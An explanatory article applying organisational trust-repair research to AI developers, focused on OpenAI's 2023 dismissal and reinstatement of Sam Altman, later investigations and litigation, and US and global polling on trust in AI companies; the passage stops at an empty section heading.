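# Rebuilding public trust in AI developers after governance crises

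## What does it mean to trust an AI developer, and to repair that trust?

AI developers are companies that train large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Outsiders see these products but little of how a company tested a model before release, what managers did with the results, or who inside could have stopped the release. Anyone who depends on such a company therefore has to take a good deal on trust, as do people who never use its products but are affected by them.

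Trust in an AI developer comes under strain in a governance crisis, a public breakdown in how the company makes decisions or in who controls it. The AI industry's best-known crisis began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave almost no reasons, and took him back within days. Management scholars and psychologists have studied broken trust for about forty years, but mostly in other settings, such as job interviews, supply contracts and banks, so their terms need slight adjustment to fit an AI company.

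### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. A woman who types her medical history into a chatbot, expecting the company not to sell it, trusts the company in this sense. She knows she could lose something, and she cannot check the company's servers.

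Cooperation and predictability can look like trust, but neither is enough to meet the definition. An office worker may use a chatbot every day because his employer insists, and he need not trust anyone to do so. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict his reaction, so they tell him nothing. An AI developer that released every model on schedule, whatever its own safety testers found, would be predictable in the same way. Rising sales after a scandal are therefore weak evidence that people trust the seller.

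Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, means the qualities that make trust deserved. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed qualities to three.

- **Ability** is skill in a particular domain. A developer shows it by finding and fixing, before release, a flaw that would let strangers read other users' conversations. Skill in one domain says little about another, so the same company might be poor at judging how its chatbot affects a lonely teenager.
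- **Benevolence** is a wish to do the other party good, apart from any profit in it. A developer shows it by having its chatbot urge a distressed user to call a friend, though longer conversations would earn more.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A developer shows it by promising to hold back any model that fails its published safety tests, and then holding one back in the week a rival launches.

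The last clause of the integrity definition matters because consistency alone is not enough. A company that always pursued profit at all costs would be consistent, but most people would not credit it with integrity, because they reject the principle.

A developer can have some of the three qualities (ability, benevolence and integrity) without the others. A sincere developer without the skill to control its systems could do great harm, and a brilliant one might not care about the people who use its products. Mayer and colleagues argued that a perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust. Because people act on their impressions, they may trust a developer that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. People also differ in how readily they trust others before they know anything about them. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship,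 when a person has heard things from third parties but has had few dealings of her own. Much of the public is in roughly that position with AI companies.

Their model described one person trusting another. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, extended its three qualities to organisations. Ability became the organisation's collective competence, benevolence its care for the people it affects, and integrity its consistent adherence to an acceptable code of conduct. They added that an organisation's members, rather than the organisation itself, display trustworthiness, through repeated dealings that its rules and culture encourage. Someone who says she trusts OpenAI may mean its software, its staff, its structure or one well-known leader.

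### The answers, the company and its leaders

Opinion surveys often run at least three of these together.

One object of trust is the AI system and its answers. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. Mayer and colleagues meant trust in a party that the truster sees as having a will of its own. People disagree about whether software qualifies, but researchers still apply the three qualities to it. The index in *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how Americans picture AI, has one survey item for each quality. The integrity item is "I believe that AI will be safe and secure to use." A respondent who disagrees might doubt the software, or the company that secures it.

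The company is a separate object of trust, and pollsters can ask about it directly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave respondents separate statements about AI companies. Some concern ability (their technology is impressive, their products keep getting better). Another, that the companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, comes close to benevolence. A third, that they are upfront about limitations and risks, concerns integrity. A company could score well on ability and badly on benevolence and integrity.

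People may judge an AI company separately from its leader. TechSpot reported that in a CNBC poll, 31% trusted Altman, 30% Elon Musk and 24% Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The sample was Americans aged 18 to 34, according to Common Dreams (2026). Yet Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 highly visible companies for reputation in the Axios Harris poll, as Axios (2026) reported in May. The two polls put different questions to different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. The large share of people with no view of a leader is stronger evidence. In a Morning Consult poll that the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) published in January, 44% of respondents had no opinion of Altman, against 18% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. This was more than two years after the dispute over Altman's job, so many Americans could not have been basing their trust or distrust of OpenAI on him.

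Leaders still affect how people who watch them closely see a company. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed the staff of one organisation for 14 months and measured their trust in top management specifically. That trust rose when managers introduced an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable, because staff came to see the managers as more able, benevolent and honest.

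Many headline figures do not measure trust in any one of the three objects. A February 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trust "AI" not much or not at all, but respondents could have been thinking of wrong answers, the industry, or the prospect of losing a job. The yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026) covers how businesses in general use AI, including businesses that are not AI developers, such as a bank with a chatbot. People do distinguish between the objects when researchers' methods allow it. In interviews that an AI interviewer conducted for YouGov, 32% of respondents brought up corporate responsibility, while more complained that they could not rely on AI's information. Ryan and colleagues, cited in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), found in interviews that users of AI health apps separated their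 confidence in the output from their trust in the company. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in AI companies, AI technologies and government separately.

### Who does the trusting

The people who trust or distrust an AI developer stand in very different places.

- Staff stake their careers on the company and see its conduct from the inside.
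- Directors oversee the managers, but depend on those same managers for much of what they know.
- Investors risk money.
- Officials decide whether to buy the company's systems, and how far to let it police itself.
- Users hand over private information and act on the answers they get.
- The wider public may have no dealings with the company and still bears the consequences if a system costs jobs or helps a criminal.

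Different groups trust an organisation for different reasons. *What Matters to Whom?* (Pirson and Malhotra, 2007) surveyed 1,298 employees, customers, investors and suppliers of four European organisations, among them a German logistics company and a Swiss university. In every group, people who saw the organisation as honest and shared its values trusted it more. Employees' trust was also related to how well they thought it was managed, but not to its technical quality, while customers' trust was related to technical quality but not to management. Both mattered to investors and suppliers. Believing that the organisation cared about them was associated with greater trust among employees and customers, but made no detectable difference among investors and suppliers. *Foundations of Organizational Trust*, the later journal version, kept the main conclusion that the grounds for trust vary by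 group. The data are correlations from a single survey, and none of the four organisations made AI. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI company could gain users' trust by releasing an excellent model while losing its employees' trust through chaotic management.

A single act can also push two groups apart because they hold different principles. Early in 2026 President Trump and his defense secretary ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, The Washington Times (2026) reported, after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the pollsters behind Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked about the refusal in May, they found praise for it across party lines, and some respondents took the ban as a point in the company's favour. What officials treated as grounds for cutting the company off, many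 citizens took as evidence of character. (The poll recorded approval of one decision, which is not quite the same as a rise in trust.)

Different parts of the public can also view the same developer differently. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Remedies can also affect groups differently. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) describes research on the German engineering company Siemens after its bribery scandal. Stricter internal rules tended to rebuild trust among outsiders, but they demotivated employees and gave them less freedom in dealing with customers.

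### Two kinds of violation

When a company lets people down, the effect on their trust depends a lot on why they think it happened. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* (2018) notes that trust researchers generally sort breaches into competence violations, which people attribute to a lack of skill or care, and integrity violations, which they attribute to dishonesty or bad principles. The scheme has no separate class for failures of benevolence, so it is hard to apply to a company that breaks no promises but does not care what happens to some of its users.

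The same act can be a failure of competence or of integrity. In an experiment reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), students watched a videotaped interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. Her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version, the accusation was that she did not know the tax code well enough. In the other, it was that she had understated the gains on purpose. Similarly, if an AI company claimed to have run a safety test that it had not run, a team might have lost track of the test, or managers might have known and signed the claim anyway.

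People draw stronger conclusions about someone's character from a breach of integrity than from a failure of competence. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people infer character from conduct. Most people believe that a competent person sometimes fails but an incompetent one cannot succeed at something hard, so they give one success more weight than one failure. They reason the opposite way about honesty. They believe a dishonest person behaves well when it benefits them or someone is watching, while an honest person never cheats, so a single fraud outweighs a long clean record. In the researchers' comparison, one home run is enough to make someone a home-run hitter, and one embezzlement is enough to make someone an embezzler. Kurt Dirks, one of the four researchers, said in the WashU news article *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that once people blame a breach on someone's integrity,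 they give the bad act more weight than any later show of repentance. Kim and colleagues, and others after them, went on to test which responses work best for each kind of breach.

An unexplained leadership dispute is hard to classify as a violation of integrity or competence, because the public knows neither what the breach was nor who committed it. Suppose a board removes its chief executive, says almost nothing, and reinstates him. The few public facts fit several explanations. He may have misled the directors, which would be an integrity violation. The directors may have acted in good faith but handled the matter badly, which would be a competence violation. Or they may have been right about him and given in to pressure, which would cast doubt on the company's assurance that its board is in charge. Gillespie and Dietz observe that blame is usually more diffuse when an organisation fails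 than when one person wrongs another, and silence makes it more so.

People form judgments while they wait for an explanation. Bachmann and colleagues write that those affected typically assume the worst when they get none. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, 71 students rated the job applicant just before she was accused and again just after, before she could reply. Whether the charge was ignorance or fraud, it lowered their view of both her competence and her honesty. The researchers guessed that stopping the tape at that point left viewers wondering what else might come out. A job interview is very different from a boardroom, but most people know an AI company's directors no better than those students knew the applicant.

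An accused party can have good reasons for staying silent. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) defines reticence as a statement that one cannot or will not confirm or deny an allegation, and lists confidentiality, the interests of third parties and an open investigation among the reasons for it. Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether the silence is principled or hides guilt.

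### Repair and complete repair

*How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of the research, defines trust repair as any increase in trust above its level after the transgression. Repair is complete when trust returns to its level before the transgression.

Suppose a company's trust score in a survey is 60 before a scandal, 35 just after it, and 45 a year later. The company has regained 10 of the 25 points it lost, and the repair would be complete only if the score returned to 60. A pollster needs all three scores to see this. Without the 35, the pollster would see a 15-point fall and miss the recovery, and without the 60, they would not know how much trust was still missing.

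The definition also does not depend on what caused trust to rise. A rise from 35 to 45 counts as repair whether the company reformed itself, the public forgot the crisis, or people warmed to the whole industry. To attribute the rise to a particular reform, a researcher also needs to compare the company with a similar one that did not reform, or compare people who heard of the reform with people who did not.

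Regaining trust may take more than winning it did. Kim and colleagues point out that people often start with a surprising amount of trust in strangers, assuming they deserve it until proven otherwise. A violation destroys that assumption and can push trust below where it began. The offender then has to overcome bad expectations as well as create good ones, while the memory of the offence stays vivid. Some writers conclude that trust never fully returns. In his Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Can You Put Humpty Together Again?*, Sharma found that they had based this claim more on philosophy than on data. He tested one route to complete repair, in which an accused party backs a denial with evidence, but the results were inconclusive.

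His experiments also found that strong control systems were better than weak ones at getting people to cooperate again after a breach, but were associated with lower trust afterwards. A company under tight supervision might therefore keep its customers and partners without anyone trusting it more.

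## What happened in OpenAI's leadership dispute, and what was never explained?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 its nonprofit board still controlled the for-profit company that makes ChatGPT. The directors could dismiss the chief executive at their discretion, and Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion, could not overrule them. Three of the six directors were co-founders who worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

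### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The only reason their public statement gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work. The statement, which TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quoted at length, also thanked him for his contributions and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.

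Brockman quit the same day, complaining that the board had left him out of the decision. Murati tried to rehire Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday, 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2023). They made up most of the company, and Microsoft's new team gave them somewhere to go. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, said he regretted his part in it.

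Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman did not get his board seat back at first. Shear wrote that the outcome had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", but he did not explain what the danger had been.

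Within five days the public knew who had won, but not whether the charge against Altman was true. The new board promised an investigation without withdrawing the charge or standing by it.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw that investigation. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale, a large American firm. Both men owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back. This does not show that they were biased, but they had good reason to fear a finding that Altman had lied to his directors, because the new board would then have had to reopen a dispute that had nearly led most of the staff to leave.

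The review took three months. By the account that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and people who had advised the old board. OpenAI did not publish their report. It released a summary of a few paragraphs, with these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
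- The directors' statement of 17 November accurately recounted their decision and their reasons.
- They expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- They did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors, customers or business partners.
- They acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
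- They had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The second and last findings are easy to misread. If the statement accurately gave the directors' reasons, then they sincerely believed that Altman had not been candid, but OpenAI did not disclose whether the lawyers thought the directors were right. Conduct that "did not mandate removal" could be blameless, or it could give directors good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without obliging them to. The summary does not describe the conduct, the "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the old board, or the additional issues that the lawyers found on their own.

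OpenAI published findings that the old directors had been hasty and had misjudged the consequences, which trust researchers would call a competence violation. It did not describe the integrity violation alleged against Altman. News reports had the same emphasis. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) opened with the directors' failure to foresee the turmoil or to hear Altman out. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith and that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop (2024). His wording made the board's accusation against Altman sound like a falling-out between them.

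OpenAI's board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman his seat back and elected three more directors. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and extra board committees. The company did not explain which past problem each of these was meant to fix, and the published findings do not mention conflicts of interest.

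### Toner's account

The former directors gave few details in public for six months. In May 2024, Toner offered examples on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. According to her, the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. After she co-wrote a research paper that displeased him, she said, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She added that in the month before the dismissal, two executives had brought the board screenshots and said that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company.

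Toner also said the directors acted quickly and told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do all he could to stop them if he found out. WilmerHale had criticised the lack of notice as a mistake, while Toner described it as a precaution. That same month, Toner and McCauley argued publicly that AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves.

Taylor regretted that Toner kept returning to issues he thought WilmerHale had already examined thoroughly. He and Summers also answered the former directors in *The Economist*, writing that since joining the board they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They pointed out that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI had earlier described Altman's ownership of the fund as temporary.

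Toner was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat, and listeners had only her word for most of this. But her examples were specific, and the replies did not address them directly. The reply that ChatGPT seemed minor in 2022 gives a reason Altman might not have mentioned it to the board, but does not deny that he failed to. Taylor and Summers had worked with him only since his return, when he had every reason to be open with directors, so their good experience is little evidence of how he behaved before. The WilmerHale finding on safety did not contradict her either. She was complaining about Altman's honesty with the board, including about safety processes, while the lawyers had found only that the board did not act because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

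### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" in *The New Yorker*. They had spoken with more than 100 people, according to AI Directory. They also drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. According to Semafor's summary of the article, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors had taken the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with so much power.

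In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quoted many passages from Farrow and Marantz's account. Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages and sent them to fellow directors in a form that deleted itself. Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither his documents nor Amodei's contained a smoking gun. Instead, they described an accumulation of smaller things: Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, told conflicting stories about who should appear on a live stream, and dissembled about safety requirements. The directors' statement may have been so vague partly because any one of these episodes would have sounded petty in a press release, and the pattern was hard to convey without them.

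Other episodes were more serious. Microsoft had let people in India use an early version of ChatGPT without having finished the mandatory safety review, and Altman did not mention this in many hours of briefings to the board. McCauley heard of it from an employee as she left a meeting. Altman had also promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to, and the board was alarmed when it later found out. Brockman called the promise informal and "purely altruistic". In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Four people who worked on or near that team said it actually got between one and two per cent. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better chips for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

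Farrow and Marantz also described a call soon after the dismissal in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the journalists that he did not recall the exchange, and he gave similar answers about several other episodes. He later replied to the article in a blog post. Thezvi, no admirer of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious.

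The article added more to what the public knew about the WilmerHale review than to what it knew about Altman. The lawyers had delivered their findings orally and, as Tech Brew noted, had produced no written report. In 2024 OODA Loop had written that the lawyers submitted a report which OpenAI chose not to publish. But OpenAI's own announcement said only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times", which fits an oral report. Without a written report, there is no document to leak, obtain through a court or compare with the summary. Farrow and Marantz found current and former employees who were shocked at how little the company had disclosed.

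Altman told the journalists he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". That person was anonymous, so readers cannot weigh the two claims against each other. If the person was right, some of the directors supervising Altman never heard the evidence about him. Some board members said that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

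### Musk v. Altman

That spring, many of the same people testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a commercial company, a conversion that OpenAI completed in October 2025. He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to charity and Altman removed from his posts. Musk also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI called the case sour grapes.

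Musk's lawyers used the 2023 board dispute to attack Altman's honesty. Musk claimed he was reacting to the same deceptive conduct the board had noticed when it dismissed Altman. Toner and McCauley told the jury about their decision, and Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about criticisms from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that his memo to the outside directors had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, that most of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked every claim with the people involved. The directors therefore had more evidence for their statement than they made public, but part of it was second-hand.

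Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo asked him whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He told the court he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Speaking about 2023, he said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's summary had used similar language two years earlier.

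On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form and did not reach the allegations themselves. The judge said substantial evidence supported the finding on timing. Musk called it a calendar technicality and announced an appeal.

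OpenAI escaped Musk's claims, but no court has decided whether Altman was dishonest. A ruling on the merits might not have settled that either. The jurors would have had to decide whether OpenAI's founders made Musk a binding promise about the nonprofit and broke it, not whether Altman misled his directors in 2023. OpenAI denies that its founders ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

### Altman's stakes in other companies

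The trial added most to the public record on Altman's personal investments, which neither the directors' statement nor OpenAI's summary had mentioned. Molo showed the court a list of nine companies in which Altman had invested and which had done business with OpenAI. His holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. He also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras was only $3.2 million, but OpenAI had a $10 billion computing deal with the company. He had sold his Reddit shares by then, which had been worth over $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024, the year it signed a content partnership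 with OpenAI.

Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI, which makes the list more important, because a deal that is poor for OpenAI could still be good for him. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed an energy agreement in 2024. By his account, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. On Reddit, he said the board was to approve any final terms and that other people had been in the room with him. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were exploring a larger deal.

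These interests may have played a part in the dismissal. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. He quoted reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors had wanted Altman out partly because they knew so little about his personal investments. Comer was relying on press reports and did not claim to have evidence of his own. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review does not rule out this motive. The lawyers found that the directors had not dismissed Altman because of OpenAI's finances, but the summary contains nothing about his own.

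Comer also cited reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Some employees had avoided the chat channel about the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. Comer noted that Brockman owned stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund. After Altman's return, the new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review such conflicts but disclosed no details. Comer asked for a briefing on that committee, and for every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015, by 22 May.

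Four days after his letter, ten state attorneys general, all Republicans, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings, to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would have little choice about owning the shares, because the pension funds hold index funds that would include OpenAI. The SEC declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Bloomberg Law (*State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said in April that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", according to Fortune (2026).

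A share offering would require OpenAI to disclose some of this, since American companies that sell shares to the public must report significant dealings with their executives. OpenAI had confidentially filed for an offering with the SEC by early June 2026. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the process to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. In September, however, Altman ruled out a listing before 2027, according to SmartAsset.

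### What is established

- Four directors dismissed Altman because they believed he had not been candid with them, and the company's own lawyers found that this was their real reason.
- Sutskever had given the outside directors written material against Altman before they acted.
- The directors did not hear Altman's side first, and gave key stakeholders no warning.
- Three of the four lost their seats after most of the staff threatened to leave.
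- Two directors who joined as part of Altman's return oversaw the review of his dismissal, and OpenAI published only a short summary of it.
- At the end of 2025 Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI.

### What the public has not been told

- Which statements or omissions the directors had in mind when they wrote "not consistently candid".
- Whether the WilmerHale lawyers concluded that Altman had misled the board, and what conduct they judged insufficient to "mandate removal".
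- Which questions Taylor and Summers asked the lawyers to answer, and why the review ended without a written report.
- Whether every director who joined after Altman's return heard the findings.
- How much Altman's private investments contributed to his dismissal.
- Which of his deals the audit committee has examined, and whether it has ever stopped one.

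## Did public trust in AI companies fall afterwards?

Pollsters had no warning that OpenAI's board would dismiss Altman, so most of the evidence on whether the dispute reduced public trust in AI companies comes from surveys that were already running for other reasons. Most of these surveys are yearly, and few name a company. They show fairly clearly how American opinion changed between 2023 and 2026, but they are much weaker evidence of why it changed.

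### Before and after November 2023

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is a yearly Bentley University and Gallup survey that asks American adults "how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The 2023 board dispute happened between the first two surveys. Gallup (2025) gives the results, interview dates and margins of error for the first three years, and Gallup (2026) adds the fourth.

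| Interviews | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" | Margin of sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 21% | ±1.8 points |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 23% | ±2.1 points |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 31% | ±2.8 points |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 27% | about ±2.7 points (estimated from the sample size) |

Trust rose by two points across the dispute. The margins of error in the table apply to percentages near 50. For percentages near 22, they are roughly 1.5 and 1.7 points, which gives a margin of about 2.3 points on the change. Even allowing for rounding, trust is unlikely to have fallen by more than about a point. The share of people who did not trust businesses at all also dropped, from 38% to 33%.

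The Gallup results make a large and lasting fall in trust very unlikely, at least on this question. Gallup could easily have missed a small or brief fall. If one American in ten followed the dispute closely, and a fifth of them stopped trusting businesses with AI because of it, the national figure would drop by two points, which is within the margin of error. The question would also miss some lost trust because it asks about businesses in general, and someone who stopped trusting OpenAI might still trust their bank to use AI. Trust also had little room to fall, since Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* had already found in the 2023 survey that 79% of Americans did not trust companies to use AI responsibly.

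Gallup's 2024 interviews began more than five months after Altman's return, so the series would not show a fall in trust in December that had reversed by April. It also can't be used to measure trust repair, which requires a score from just after the violation.

Trust might also have risen faster without the dispute, but the yearly figures are weak evidence for this. Trust rose by only two points in the year that included the dispute and by eight in the next, even though Toner publicly accused Altman of lying to the board in late May 2024, at the start of that second year.

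### Whether the fall in 2026 is real

The four-point fall from 2025 to 2026 only just exceeds sampling error. Gallup interviewed 3,007 people in 2025 and 3,270 in 2026. If both had been simple random samples, the 95% margin on the change would be:

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 3,007 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 3,270) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

A four-point fall would easily exceed that. But Gallup gives some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes its estimates less precise. A simple random sample of 3,007 people would have a margin of ±1.8 points for a percentage near 50, whereas Gallup reports ±2.8. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 2.5, so Gallup's 3,007 interviews are about as precise as 1,200 from a simple random sample. If the design effect was the same in both years, the margin on the change grows to about 3.5 points.

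Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because Gallup publishes whole percentages and the exact fall could be anywhere from three to five points. The fall is probably real, but there is some reason to think it could be noise.

The evidence for a fall among young adults is stronger. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust among people aged 18 to 29 fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. If that age group made up a fifth of each sample, roughly its share of the adult population, the margin of error on the change in trust would be about 7.5 points, less than the 10-point fall. Republicans' trust fell from 41% to 35%, but if they made up a third of each sample, the margin would be about 6.5 points, so that fall could be due to chance.

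Gallup's 2026 interviews came at a bad time for OpenAI. *The New Yorker* had published its investigation of Altman in April, and the interviews ended on 11 May, the day before he testified in Musk's lawsuit. The article may have deepened the decline in trust, but the decline began months before the article or the testimony. The polling firm Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averaged the results for ten AI brands as net trust, the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it. The average rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

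### Edelman, Pew and Anthropic's survey

Like Gallup, the public relations firm Edelman found no fall in trust in the technology sector. In its Trust Barometer, a yearly survey in 28 countries, 76% of respondents trusted the sector in both the 2024 edition (World Economic Forum, 2024) and the 2025 edition (Edelman, *Insights for the Technology Sector*, 2025). Interviews for the 2026 edition ran from 23 October to 18 November 2025 (Edelman, 2026). If earlier editions kept a similar timetable, most of the 2024 interviews took place before or during the dispute, and the 2025 interviews about a year after it.

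The technology sector also includes makers of phones and televisions, however, and people trust it much more than they trust AI. In Edelman's 2025 results, only 49% of respondents worldwide trusted AI as a technology, with 32% in the United States and 72% in China. Trust in technology companies then fell by three points worldwide in the 2026 edition (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). But trust in schools, health care and banks fell as well, and social media was the only business category to gain. Governance crises at AI companies are unlikely to have caused such a broad decline.

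The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question does not mention AI companies. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reprints the full series. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. Pew ran the 2023 survey that summer, after the release of ChatGPT but before the dispute. The share has hardly changed since, at 51%, then 50%, then 52% in June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.8 points for the latest survey of 3,488 adults, so sampling error could account for all the movement since 2023.

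Younger people have become more worried about AI even though the overall trend is flat. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up 24 points from 2021. They used to be the hopeful age group, but they are now more worried than any other except people over 65.

The largest survey is too recent to show a trend. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 for its Anthropic Public Record series. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but it had no obvious reason to want that result. People who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted the companies more, but they were only about 6% of the population and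 tended to be young, male and university-educated.

The national figures have a margin of error of ±0.6 points, but there is no earlier figure to show whether 15% was a fall. The 15% also doesn't contradict Gallup's 27%, because trusting a firm to use a technology responsibly is a smaller concession than trusting it to decide how the technology develops.

### Scores for individual companies

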